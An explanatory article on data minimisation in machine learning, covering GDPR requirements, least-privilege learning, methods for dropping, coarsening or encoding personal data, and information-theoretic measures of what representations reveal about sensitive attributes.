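# Data minimisation in machine learning: keeping what a task needs and discarding sensitive inferences

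## What data minimisation asks of a learning system

Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect, use and keep only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. It is a basic rule of European data protection law, and the privacy laws of California and Brazil contain versions of it. *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), reports that fines for violations have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

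Machine learning makes data minimisation harder. A machine-learning model is a program that finds statistical patterns in many past examples and applies them to new cases, and developers have usually assumed that more data will improve its predictions. The same patterns also let others guess facts that a person never disclosed, so an organisation can delete a sensitive detail from its records and still reveal it by sharing the remaining data.

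### The rule in law and in computer security

The most often cited wording comes from Article 5(1)(c) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a paper on software that spots unusual events in video, treats these as separate tests. Data are adequate if they are good enough for the system to do its job, relevant if each category has a demonstrable connection to the purpose, and limited to what is necessary if the organisation keeps to the minimum. Adequacy limits how much data can be removed, so a hospital that strips its records until its predictions become useless also fails the requirement.

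Applying these tests requires knowing the purpose of the processing. Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b), organisations must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Recital 39 adds that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. Article 5(2) makes the organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complies, which is awkward for machine learning because, as *Only Whats Necessary* points out, the usual systems have no direct way to measure adequacy, relevance or necessity.

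The rule is broad because the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who could be identified, directly or indirectly. EU governments want to keep that definition in the current negotiations over amendments, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026).

Computer security has had a similar rule for much longer. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of these, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and they gave the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example. Their main reason was that a faulty program with few privileges can do little harm. The principle also leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody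 misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder also described something close to purpose limitation, which they called putting strings on information. For example, people who give their income figures to a tax adviser want to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. At the time, the few computer systems that could enforce such a restriction were incomplete.

Saltzer and Schroeder concentrated on direct access, in which a program reads a stored item. They largely left aside information acquired indirectly, for example when somebody asks a database for the average of a set of numbers that they may not see. To apply least privilege to machine learning, where information is acquired indirectly, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, redefined a privilege as the ability to learn the value of a particular attribute.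 Their principle requires that the data a person shares for a prediction reveal nothing beyond what the predicted label reveals. This is much stricter than restricting access to a file, because it covers everything a clever recipient could infer from the data.

### A hospital and its cloud provider

In an example from Staab and colleagues' survey, a hospital gathers data about its patients from paper forms, online surveys and medical devices. It wants to predict how likely each patient is to develop a certain disease, but it lacks the resources to train or run a model, so it sends the data to a cloud provider that does both. Under the GDPR, the hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and the provider is a processor acting on the hospital's behalf.

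The input, X, is the patient's record (laboratory results, age, device readings). The task label, Y, is what the system is meant to predict, here whether the patient develops the disease. A sensitive attribute, S, is a fact about the patient that the recipient should not learn, such as race or pregnancy. S need not be one of the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, which include ethnic origin, religious belief and health.

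Instead of X, the hospital can send a representation of it, Z. This is a list of numbers computed from X by an encoder, the part of a model that turns an input into such a list. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) examines chest X-ray systems that turn each image into a list of 512 or 768 numbers. Ideally, Z keeps what the provider needs to predict Y and loses the rest.

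Utility is how well the provider can predict Y from whatever the hospital shares. Leakage is how much better an attacker guesses something after seeing the shared data than before. If 95 of every 100 patients do not have diabetes, an attacker who has seen nothing can guess "no diabetes" every time and be right 95% of the time. An attacker who has seen the data and is still right 95% of the time has gained no accuracy. Stadler and colleagues therefore compare an attacker's success with that of the best blind guess. An attack that targets a sensitive attribute of a particular person is called attribute inference.

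Researchers often express both utility and leakage in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. Mutual information, written I(S;Z), is the number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the uncertainty about S, on average over all patients. Suppose that half the patients are women and that the encoder's output is a single digit, 0 or 1. Women make up 90% of the patients with a 1 and 10% of those with a 0. Before seeing the digit, the attacker has one bit of uncertainty about a patient's sex. Afterwards the split is 90–10, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits, and the attacker's success rate rises from 50% to 90%. The same calculation with Y in place of S measures utility. If I(S;Z) is zero, S and Z are statistically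 independent, and the digit doesn't help the attacker guess a patient's sex.

### Six places to attack

Data pass through the hospital's system in two stages. During training, many patients supply records, perhaps after withholding an answer or adding random noise on their own devices. The hospital merges the records, drops some measurements, removes names and sends the result to the provider, which trains the model. During prediction (also called inference), a new patient's measurements take the same route, and the provider returns a risk score. The hospital may keep a copy of the data at either stage. Staab and colleagues consider an attacker at six points in this process.

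| Name in the survey | What the attacker obtains in the hospital example |
|---|---|
| T-Collect | The raw training data, as patients hand them over |
| T-Preprocess | The prepared training records, before the provider trains on them |
| I-Collect | A new patient's data, as the patient submits them for a prediction |
| I-Preprocess | The new patient's prepared data, just before they go to the provider |
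| A-Store | Whatever the hospital keeps in storage, at any time |
| A-Model | The trained model, at any time after training |

The attacker T-Collect could be someone intercepting the data in transit or, if patients have reason to distrust it, the hospital itself. The analysis of the risk is the same in both cases. Unlike the other attackers, A-Model holds no records and has to work backwards from the trained model, for instance to find out whether a given patient was among the training examples.

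The patient has to trust everyone who receives the data before it is protected. If the patient's phone replaces an exact age with an age band before sending anything, neither the hospital nor anyone after it sees the exact age. If the hospital makes the replacement, the patient has to trust the hospital but not the provider. If the only protection is in the training, the patient has to trust both. The provider might train with differential privacy, which guarantees that a computation's output changes little when somebody adds, removes or replaces one person's record. That limits what the holder of the finished model can learn about any one patient, but the hospital and the provider have already had the full records, and so has anyone who broke into either of them.

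Protecting data at an early stage also protects it at later stages "in many cases", according to Staab and colleagues. Encryption is an exception. Some schemes let a provider train on encrypted records without reading them, which defeats an attacker at the collection stage. But under ideal conditions the finished model is identical to one trained on the plain records, so an attacker who obtains the model can learn just as much from it. In federated learning, patients' devices keep the records and send only proposed changes to the model, but a curious collector can extract whole training examples from those changes. A measure that covers only the training data also does nothing to protect a patient who arrives later and wants a prediction.

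### Fewer records, less detail or a different form

Staab and colleagues classify data minimisation methods by how they change the table of records. Horizontal minimisation removes rows, which for a hospital means collecting data on fewer patients. This protects the excluded patients from this particular system, but the rest are as exposed as before.

Vertical minimisation reduces what each row contains. The hospital may leave out an attribute, coarsen it by recording an age band instead of an age (the papers call this generalisation), or add random noise to it. When the hospital drops or coarsens a column, anyone who reads the table can see what is missing, and a clerk can make the change by hand on a paper form.

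Transformative minimisation replaces the record with something people cannot read, such as the encoder's list of numbers. This can discard much more information than deleting a few columns, and it also works for images and text, which have no columns to delete. But nobody can tell by looking at 768 numbers whether they still reveal the patient's race, so someone has to test for it. The usual test is a probe, a classifier trained afterwards to predict an attribute from the representations.

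Askari and Golnari passed X-rays from 15,000 patients in CheXpert, a public collection, through ready-made encoders and ran such probes on the results. They write that representations of such images encode the patient's sex, age and self-reported race, although clinicians cannot tell race from the image itself. Turning a record into numbers therefore does not minimise it in any sense that matters to a patient. Training for a narrow task does not prevent this either. Stadler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Song and Shmatikov in which the features of a model trained to classify gender also revealed race.

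### Why deleting a column is not enough

Suppose the hospital decides that the provider doesn't need to know patients' sex and deletes that column. The table still contains height, haemoglobin level and prescriptions, all of which correlate with sex. Features that stand in for a missing attribute are called proxies. Fairness researchers have studied them for years, because lenders and employers long tried to avoid discrimination by keeping race and sex out of their models. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls that approach ineffective, since other features encode the same information. A single feature may be enough to reveal the attribute, such as the name on a résumé. In other cases it takes a combination, such as the pages in a person's browsing history, none of which need be revealing alone. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on lending, gives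 ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples of proxies.

Exploiting proxies takes no special skill. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes an attack on a representation in which the attacker collects examples whose sensitive attribute is known, pairs each with its representation and trains an ordinary classifier on the pairs. Getting the examples is the hard part, because the attacker needs the true attribute for some of the people in the data and a way to match them to their records. A cloud provider with other customers, or with access to a public register, might well have both.

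The number of columns is a poor measure of minimisation. Staab and colleagues call counting features naive because a table with five columns may reveal as much as one with fifty. Averages can mislead too. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are men and that one patient in a hundred has a prostate test on file, all of them men. Knowing whether a patient has had the test yields only about 0.01 bits about sex on average, because the odds barely change for the 99 in a hundred without one. But if a patient has had the test, an attacker can be certain that he is a man. Sharma therefore judges a feature by its most revealing value or range of values, arguing that one such value or range is enough for a model to treat a subgroup differently.

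The hospital could also delete the proxies, as lenders typically do. Sharma notes that this makes lenders' predictions less accurate, because the same features help predict who will repay. The hospital could have the same problem with haemoglobin, which differs between men and women but may also be the best early sign of the disease. In such a case, according to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, a representation that is useful for the task may still share information with the sensitive attribute. The same is true if the attribute correlates with the task label itself. When men develop a disease far more often than women, even a yes-or-no prediction with no other data attached improves the provider's guess about the patient's sex.

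## Collecting fewer and coarser inputs

Dropping rows, dropping columns and coarsening values all leave a table that people can still read. In experiments, models usually needed far less than the full table. The size of the privacy gain is less clear, and the researchers who measured it found that it depends heavily on which data are removed.

### The smallest table that still works

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, wrote the legal rule as an optimisation problem. They start with a table that has one row per person and one column per feature. A second grid of the same size, the minimisation matrix, marks each entry as kept or hidden, so it can keep one patient's age and hide another's. The goal is to keep as few entries as possible while satisfying

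J(θ_min) − J(θ_full) ≤ α.

Here θ_full is a model trained on the full table, θ_min is a model trained on the minimised one, and J is a model's average error on the original table. The cap α is the largest loss of quality that the organisation will accept. This formulation treats the purpose of the processing as a measure of performance and necessity as a limit on how far performance may fall. The GDPR gives no figure for α, so someone has to choose it.

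The problem has two levels because judging a matrix requires training a model on the entries it keeps. Trying every matrix is infeasible even for tiny tables. A table of ten patients with five features each has 50 entries, so trying every matrix would take 2⁵⁰ training runs, or about a quadrillion.

Ganesh and colleagues therefore tried three approximations. The first estimates how much the error would change if a single entry were removed, and keeps the entries that matter most. It assumes small changes, so it becomes unreliable once most of the table is gone. The second trains models on many random selections and compares the average error with and without each entry, assuming that entries don't affect one another. The third, an evolutionary algorithm, makes neither assumption but needs much more computing. It starts with a population of random matrices, hides ten kept entries and restores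 ten hidden ones, combines pairs of matrices, trains a model on every result and retains the best.

They ran these methods on records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. The evolutionary algorithm cut the table to 18.75% of its entries, and the model's accuracy fell by 2%. When they allowed a 5% fall, 6.25% of the entries were enough. The model was a logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much data a large neural network would need.

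The algorithm also selected different entries each time. Ganesh and colleagues ran it five times on the bank data, keeping a quarter of the entries in each run, and no two runs shared more than 25.51% of their entries. If that figure is the share of one run's entries that also appear in the other, two random selections would overlap about as much. An organisation therefore can't show that an entry is necessary by pointing to one minimised table that contains it, because another table without it may work just as well.

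Most organisations would start with feature selection, which is simpler and drops whole columns for everyone. Common methods rank features by how strongly they correlate with the task label, or remove them one by one while checking how accuracy changes. Ganesh and colleagues showed that, in an idealised case where the features are independent and all the data are normally distributed, dropping a set of features increases the mean squared error by the sum of Cov(Y, xᵢ)² / σᵢ² over the dropped features. Here Cov(Y, xᵢ) is the covariance of feature i with the task label, and σᵢ² is the feature's variance. Dropping a feature that is unrelated to the label therefore adds no error. Real features overlap, however, so two columns with the same content may both look valuable by this formula even though one would be enough.

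Feature selection can remove most of a system's inputs. In *From Principle to Practice*, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2023) cite the Norwegian Tax Authority, which reported that its system for detecting tax errors used only 30 of the 500 variables it had considered. But the remaining variables keep their full detail, as Staab and colleagues note in their later survey, and the usual methods need the complete data to determine which variables to drop.

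### Why a smaller table can reveal as much

Ganesh and colleagues tested whether their minimised tables protected anyone after a data breach. In the re-identification test, an attacker with a copy of the original records tries to match each one to its row in the minimised table, ranking the rows by how closely their visible entries agree with the record. The attacker scores 1 if the right row always comes first. A right row in second place counts as one half, in third place as one third, and so on.

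On 1,797 images of handwritten digits, the score stayed close to 1 for most algorithms even when only about 20% of the data remained. A few pixels are enough to tell one image from the rest, since even ten entries with four possible values each allow more than a million combinations. Feature selection did badly in this test on every dataset, because a single remaining column can be enough to identify people. Deleting whole rows worked better, because a person whose row is gone can't be found in the table.

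This test favours the attacker, who already has a person's complete record and so has little left to learn from finding the matching row. The reconstruction test is closer to what a patient might worry about. The attacker sees only the minimised table and gets averages and correlations from public data. They use these to fill in each hidden entry with its expected value given the visible ones. Ganesh and colleagues found that the risk remained significant even in their smallest tables. With half the pixels hidden, the attacker could still restore much of a digit.

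This is partly because the algorithms hide entries the model doesn't need, and an entry is often unnecessary because other entries contain the same information. An attacker can use those other entries as proxies for the hidden one.

Data with a lower risk of reconstruction can still have a higher risk of re-identification. The digits were easier to protect against reconstruction than the bank records, probably because their pixels vary more from image to image, but this variety also made the images easier to re-identify.

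Ganesh and colleagues then changed the selection rule to take privacy into account. Each entry gets 1 point if the original algorithm would keep it and 0 otherwise, plus a weight β times a privacy score between 0 and 1. The new rule hides the entries with the lowest totals. The privacy score used against re-identification is low for columns with many distinct values, such as telephone numbers, and high for columns with few. The score used against reconstruction is low for columns that correlate strongly, on average, with the other columns.

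With β below 1, the privacy score could only break ties among the entries the algorithm had marked to keep, or among those it had marked to hide. At β = 1.5, a hidden entry in the safest column has a total of 1.5 and a kept entry in the riskiest column has a total of 1, so they can swap. On the handwritten digits, this weight cut re-identification risk by more than half for the same drop in accuracy, with a smaller improvement in reconstruction risk. A weight of 3 gave a worse trade-off than 1.5 but a better one than ignoring privacy. The gains were similar on the bank data but not on a set of census records on employment, which Ganesh and colleagues attributed to the choice of β. An organisation that copied 1.5 without testing it on its own data might get no benefit.

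### Choosing the groups when values are coarsened

Each entry in a minimisation matrix is either present or absent. Coarsening can instead keep a less precise value, but someone has to choose the boundaries between categories.

In *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldsteen and colleagues used a decision tree, a model that sorts records with a series of tests such as "is the age at most 63?", to set the boundaries between groups of values. They measured how much detail coarsening removes with an information-loss score from research on anonymising data. For a categorical attribute, the score is the number of values in a person's group divided by the number of possible values, or zero if the exact value is kept.

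Staab and colleagues use a small medical example to show what is wrong with this as a measure of privacy. An attribute has four possible values, a₁ to a₄. Patients with a₁ or a₂ need medication and patients with a₃ or a₄ do not. One coarsening puts a₁ with a₂ and a₃ with a₄. Anyone who sees the group then knows whether the patient needs medication. Another puts a₁ with a₄ and a₂ with a₃, and if the four values are equally common, the group reveals nothing about medication. Both coarsenings have groups of two out of four values, so both score 0.5. The score counts how many values an attacker has to choose between and ignores whether they differ in any way that matters to the patient. (If the need for medication were the task label, the first grouping would of course be the right one.)

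In one procedure, an organisation collects exact data from a small group of people, under strict protection, and uses it to decide how to coarsen each attribute. From then on it collects only coarse data, for both training and predictions. In a test on census data, 3% of the records were enough to find a coarsening almost as good as one based on the full training set. The procedure groups each attribute's values separately and uses the same groups for everyone, so people can fill in the coarse values on a form without special software.

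The method that finds the groups, Privacy-aware Tree, also builds a decision tree. An ordinary tree-building algorithm tries many possible splits and picks the one that leaves the resulting groups as uniform as possible in the task label. It measures this with the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a group with a positive label. An evenly mixed group has an impurity of 0.5 and a completely uniform one has 0. Privacy-aware Tree looks for groups that are uniform in the task label and mixed in the personal attributes. For each split it computes

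(1 − w) × 2 × Gini(Y) + w × (1 − average scaled Gini of the personal attributes),

and picks the split with the lowest result. The scaling makes every Gini value run from 0 to 1, and w sets the weight on privacy.

Suppose the task is to predict employment and the only personal attribute is sex. One split produces groups in which 90% of people have the same employment status and 90% have the same sex. The Gini impurity is 0.18 for both, or 0.36 after scaling. With w = 0.5, the result is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.50. Another split produces groups that are 80% uniform in employment but evenly divided by sex, and its result is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0.32. The algorithm picks the second split because its result is lower, although it predicts employment less well. With w = 0, it would pick the first.

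When the tree is complete, the algorithm collects every threshold the tree uses for each attribute. If one branch splits age at 20 and another at 64, the form will offer three age bands: under 20, 20 to 63, and 64 or over. These bands are finer than any single branch requires, but they guarantee that the tree makes the same predictions from the coarse data as from exact data.

Staab and colleagues tested the results with eight kinds of attack. All the attackers know the coarsening rule and have a small set of exact records from which to learn how coarse values relate to exact ones. The basic attacker tries to recover every personal attribute from a coarse record. Others also know some of the person's exact attributes, or all but one of them. The rest try to link two partial records of the same person or to isolate one individual in the table.

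In a US census employment dataset, the method reduced 16 attributes with 196 possible values to 34 groups, and the model made about one more mistake per hundred people. Ten of the attributes, including race and ancestry, ended up with a single group each, so nobody would need to collect them. The basic attacker, who would have made no errors with exact data, got 23% of the personal attributes wrong. Always guessing the most common value would have got 27.5% wrong, so the grouped data still helped the attacker. For sex alone, the attacker was wrong 48% of the time, close to the error rate of a coin toss.

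Some people fare much worse than these averages suggest. When Staab and colleagues counted only an attacker's most confident guesses, on data about health insurance and with a different coarsening method, the attacker's error rate fell considerably. Unusual people also remain easy to isolate. The researchers counted how many of 223,531 people shared the rarest combination of coarse values. With 17 groups in total, meaning that a single attribute was split in two, the rarest combination covered about 52,000 people. With 33 groups and a privacy weight of 0.3, 44 people each had a unique combination. Raising the weight to 0.8 left the number of groups at 33 and reduced the number of such people to 10.

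Changing the groups later is risky too. If one leaked table puts a patient in the band 20 to 39 and a later one puts the same patient in the band 30 to 49, an attacker with both knows that the patient is in their thirties. In Staab and colleagues' tests, an attacker who combined two leaks made fewer errors than with either leak alone. Their method has no formal guarantee against any of these attacks, and the organisation has to rerun the tests on its own data.

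### Blurring people and skipping frames

An operator can reduce the information in video through visible changes, even though video has no columns to drop or coarsen. Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Only What's Necessary* with systems that detect unusual events in surveillance footage. They skipped frames, lowered the resolution, blurred people, masked them completely or removed the background. They trained a detector for each version, and also trained a second model to recognise private attributes such as gender, skin tone and relationships.

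The table gives some of their results. Detection is the probability, in percent, that the system rates an abnormal example as more suspicious than a normal one, so 50 is no better than chance. These figures come from CUHK Avenue, a public set of videos. The last column shows the second model's average precision in recognising private attributes.

| Change to the video | Detection (%) | Recognition of private attributes (%) |
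|---|---|---|
| No change | 83.01 | 70.20 |
| Keep every fifth frame | 77.06 | 68.98 |
| Blur people | 75.60 | 62.35 |
| Mask people | 68.37 | 59.10 |
| Remove background | 50.62 | 68.23 |
| Keep every fifth frame and blur people | 73.93 | 61.35 |
| Keep every fifth frame and mask people | 66.88 | 57.23 |

Discarding four out of five frames removed most of the data but hardly any of the private information, because one clear frame is enough to show what a person looks like. Removing the background was even worse, because it left the people visible and the detector did no better than chance without the surroundings.

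Aslam and colleagues first excluded every version that another version matched or beat on all their measures. The remaining versions form a Pareto frontier, where any further gain in privacy reduces detection. They judged that keeping every fifth frame and blurring it gave the best balance. That choice depends on the relative weight of detection and privacy, and an operator with a strict limit on recognition would have to mask people instead. The surveillance footage had no labels for private attributes, so these came from a separate set of 515 videos. It is also hard to say how much of the remaining 61% is leakage without the score of a blind guess for comparison.

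### Asking for what one prediction needs

A form with fixed age bands collects the same information from everyone, even though one applicant's result may be clear after a single answer and another's may not. In *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (2023), Tran and Fioretto proposed asking each person only for the features that could still change their result.

Take a loan model like the one in their example. It approves an application if

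job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income

is at least zero, and every feature lies between −1 and 1. The bank already knows the job score, while location and income are sensitive. Together, the two unknown features can move the total by at most 1 in either direction. An applicant with a job score of 1 therefore ends up between 0 and 2 and gets the loan whatever the other answers are. An applicant with 0.9 could end up anywhere between −0.1 and 1.9, so the bank has to ask another question. If the location score turns out to be −1, the total lies between 0.9 and 1.9, and the bank can approve the loan without asking about income.

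Tran and Fioretto define a core feature set as a set of disclosed features for which the model gives the same prediction with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the undisclosed features turn out to be. With δ = 0 the prediction is certain. With a larger δ, people need to disclose fewer features, but there is a small risk that the full data would have led to a different result.

The algorithm requests one feature at a time. For each feature the person has not disclosed, it estimates the likely values from the answers so far and calculates how uncertain the prediction would be, on average, once the feature was known. It requests the feature that would leave the least uncertainty, and stops when the disclosed features form a core feature set. In a linear model like the loan example, the algorithm can check quickly whether they do by adding up the largest possible effects of the missing features.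 For a neural network, it instead samples plausible values for the missing features and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which can miss an unlikely combination that would change it.

Tran and Fioretto tested this on six public datasets. With linear models, people could withhold most of their sensitive features without reducing accuracy. With small neural networks and δ = 0, they had to disclose less than half of them, and in the best cases only about 10%, with minimal loss of accuracy. With δ = 0.1, about 5% was enough.

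These percentages count only the features that the researchers labelled sensitive, usually two to five chosen at random, and the model received everything else. They also do not measure what an attacker could infer about the withheld features. The algorithm estimates a missing feature from the disclosed ones, and anyone who obtains those can do the same. The 10% is not comparable with the 18.75% for the bank table, which counts entries in training data. The survey by Staab and colleagues found that the field has no standard datasets or measures, so it is rarely possible to say which of two methods minimises more.

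### How much data is enough

Companies that recommend films or restaurants must decide how much of each customer's history to use. More history usually improves the recommendations, but the service would work without it. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, argued that "improving user experience" is too vague to count as a purpose under the GDPR, and proposed defining the purpose as a specific level of performance instead.

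Biega and colleagues experimented with about 2,500 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, who had rated an average of about 70 films each. For some of these users, the system saw only a few ratings and had to predict others. With all the available ratings, one standard algorithm had a typical error of 0.915 rating points. The error rose to 1.013 with seven ratings picked at random, but only to 0.966 with each user's seven most widely rated films, about the same as with fifteen random ones. Popular films probably helped because the algorithm makes predictions from the ratings of similar users, and it can compare two people only on films that both have rated. The researchers also found that the best way to select ratings depended on the algorithm.

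They also distinguished two versions of the legal test. Under global minimisation, a company may reduce the data as long as the average quality over all users stays within a set margin. Per-user minimisation requires the quality to stay within that margin for every user. The global version looked achievable in their experiments, but the small average loss came with large losses for some individuals. A company that reports only the average could therefore give people with unusual tastes a much worse service and still claim that the deleted data were unnecessary.

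Both versions set the same number of ratings for everybody. Learning when to stop collecting is a separate problem from choosing that number. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025), a more recent study of recommenders, argues that the data a system needs depend on the user, so a uniform limit may not be the best way to meet the legal requirement.

In *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021) looked for a point at which a company should stop collecting data. They relied on an earlier finding that a model's error tends to fall in three phases as the amount of data grows. At first the model has too little data to learn much. Then the error follows a power law, a·n^(−b), where n is the amount of data and a and b are constants. With b = 0.5, for example, halving the error takes four times as much data. Finally, more data make almost no difference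 to the error. Shanmugam and colleagues argue that collecting personal data in this last phase would be hard to justify as necessary.

In their procedure, the company collects a batch of data, trains the model on samples of increasing size and measures the error on data set aside for testing. It then fits a curve made of three power laws, one for each phase, and estimates how much the next batch would help. If the expected improvement is below a threshold, it stops. Otherwise it collects another batch and repeats the process. The three-part curve matters because the usual single curves overestimated the improvement from extra data, so a company that relied on them would have kept collecting for too long. In the researchers' film and restaurant data, 10% of the records were enough to leave the first phase.

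The procedure needs some data to start with, and collecting the rest can burden some users more than others. Some systems choose which values to collect next by how informative they are likely to be, and Shanmugam and colleagues found that these systems could take most of their data from a small group of users. The curves for individual users varied widely, and for some users more data made the predictions worse. A stopping point based on the overall curve will therefore come too late for some users and too early for others.

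### Models already in use

An organisation may have trained its model years ago on every column it had. *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance* (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2021) presents a test for an auditor who can send inputs to such a model and see its outputs, but cannot look inside. As Shanmugam and colleagues describe it, the auditor replaces a feature's real values with substitutes and checks whether the model still performs well enough. If it does, the organisation has no good reason to keep collecting that feature.

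Auditors can also use less data. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of audits for unfair treatment, reports that removing most of the features from the audit data did not affect estimates of how differently a model treats groups of people. Smaller samples also worked, but artificial records generated to resemble the real ones systematically hid disparities. The study adds that deployed models commonly include many features although a few of the strongest would perform about as well.

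Removing the surplus features from a finished model is harder than finding them. If the organisation blanks them out, the model receives inputs unlike those it learned from, and its predictions can become less accurate. Retraining solves this but takes time, and the original data may no longer be available. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025), in *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, trained a separate neural network, a metanetwork, to make the change directly. It takes a trained model's weights and produces a list of features to switch off and new weights for the rest of the model.

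The metanetwork is trained on many models for the same task. It is penalised for every feature it leaves on and for every difference between the edited model's predictions and the original's. A weighting factor sets the trade-off between these two penalties. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues compared the edited models with models reduced by ordinary feature selection, with or without retraining. On census and bank records, the edited models stayed closer to the originals, especially when many features were removed. Editing one model took 0.03 seconds, compared with about 32 seconds for selecting features and retraining.

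That speed requires long preparation, because someone must first assemble trained models for the task and train the metanetwork on them. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested it only on small networks for tabular data. They measured minimisation by the number of remaining features and ran no attacks.

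## Measuring what a representation reveals

Researchers treat the record X, the task label Y, the sensitive attribute S and the representation Z as random variables, and calculate how much one reveals about another. Counting features doesn't work for an encoder's output, because each number may mix information from the whole record. Keeping what the task needs and dropping the rest then becomes an optimisation problem, which can be written in several ways that protect different things.

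### Three ways to write the goal

The oldest version comes from research on compression. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted short descriptions of a signal that keep only its relevant part. A transcript takes up far less space than a recording of the same speech and preserves the words, but anyone who wants to identify the speaker needs other features of the sound. They therefore let a second variable, such as the task label, determine what is relevant. The information bottleneck is the encoder that minimises

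I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z).

The first term is the number of bits that Z keeps about the record, and I(Y;Z) is the number it keeps about the label. The factor β sets the most bits about the record worth keeping to gain one bit about the label. With β = 0, the best encoder gives every record the same output. As β grows, the best encoder keeps finer detail.

Tishby and colleagues showed that, with the best encoder, the probability of each output depends only on what a patient's record implies about the label. The encoder therefore treats two patients with the same disease risk alike, however else they differ. Any privacy benefit is a by-product, though, because the formula counts bits regardless of what they describe. If I(X;Z) is at most two bits, Z cannot contain more than two bits about any attribute. A patient's sex is only one bit, so this limit alone does not protect it.

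Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, considered people who want to share data X with an analyst while hiding a private fact S. Their privacy funnel chooses the released version Z to minimise I(S;Z) while keeping I(X;Z) at or above a chosen minimum R. They describe it as the opposite of the information bottleneck, because it keeps as much as possible of X and as little as possible of S. Their algorithm starts by passing every record on unchanged. At each step it merges the two outputs whose merger most reduces I(S;Z), and it stops when any further merger would push I(X;Z) below R. Choosing the best merger at each step may not give the best final result.

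The funnel protects only S. A hospital that used it to hide patients' sex would try to preserve the rest of the record, including any diagnoses. The formula also has no task label, which makes it a poor match for a legal rule that starts from a stated purpose.

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed minimising

I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Y;Z),

where γ is again a weight. I(X;Z|Y) is the number of bits that Z reveals about the record to someone who already knows the label. Because the encoder computes Z from X alone, this equals I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z), so the formula is the information bottleneck with β = γ + 1. The advantage of writing it this way is that the first term has a fixed target. An encoder that keeps five bits about the record, of which one concerns the label, has a surplus of four, and an encoder with a surplus of zero has nothing left to discard.

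Fischer wanted to make models more robust, on the theory that models that retain too much about their training data are easier to fool with manipulated inputs. The formula is still the closest of the three to data minimisation, because it penalises any information beyond the label, whatever that information is about. It does not penalise information that the label itself reveals.

### Hiding one attribute completely

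The strictest form of the funnel requires I(S;Z) to be zero, which *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) calls perfect privacy. An encoder can always meet this condition by ignoring the record, but the output is then useless. Whether a useful output exists depends on how the record, the label and the attribute are related.

Suppose a blood test has three results: low, medium and high. Women make up 20% of the patients with a low result, 50% of those with a medium one and 80% of those with a high one, and low and high results are equally common. An encoder that reports only whether the result was medium reveals nothing about sex, because half the patients are women in either case. Its output is still useful if both low and high results are signs of the disease. But if the risk of disease is 10% for a low result, 20% for a medium one and 30% for a high one, the average risk is 20%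 whether or not the result was medium. The output then gives no information about the disease, and no other encoder that completely hides sex can do better.

Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, state the general condition for records with a finite number of possible values. Roughly, it must be possible to shift probability between records in a way that changes the odds of the label but not those of the sensitive attribute. They also developed an algorithm that maximises I(Y;Z) while keeping I(S;Z) at exactly zero and I(X;Z) under a limit. Earlier, standard methods could solve this problem only when the limit was too loose to matter. The algorithm provably converges, but not necessarily to the best encoder. It also needs the joint probabilities of X, Y and S, which a hospital might estimate for a few coarse columns but not for X-ray images.

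### What an attacker gains

A patient is more likely to worry about somebody guessing a fact correctly than about bits of mutual information. Stadler and colleagues therefore measure leakage by the attacker's gain over the best blind guess,

log₂ (accuracy with Z / accuracy without Z),

where both accuracies are those of the best possible attacker. A gain of one bit means that the chance of a correct guess has doubled.

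Suppose Y and S are yes-or-no facts that agree for 80% of people, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. A provider that receives only Y can guess that S has the same value and be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% without Y. The gain is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. The mutual information I(S;Y) is only 0.28 bits, because seeing Y reduces the provider's uncertainty about S from 1 bit to 0.72 bits.

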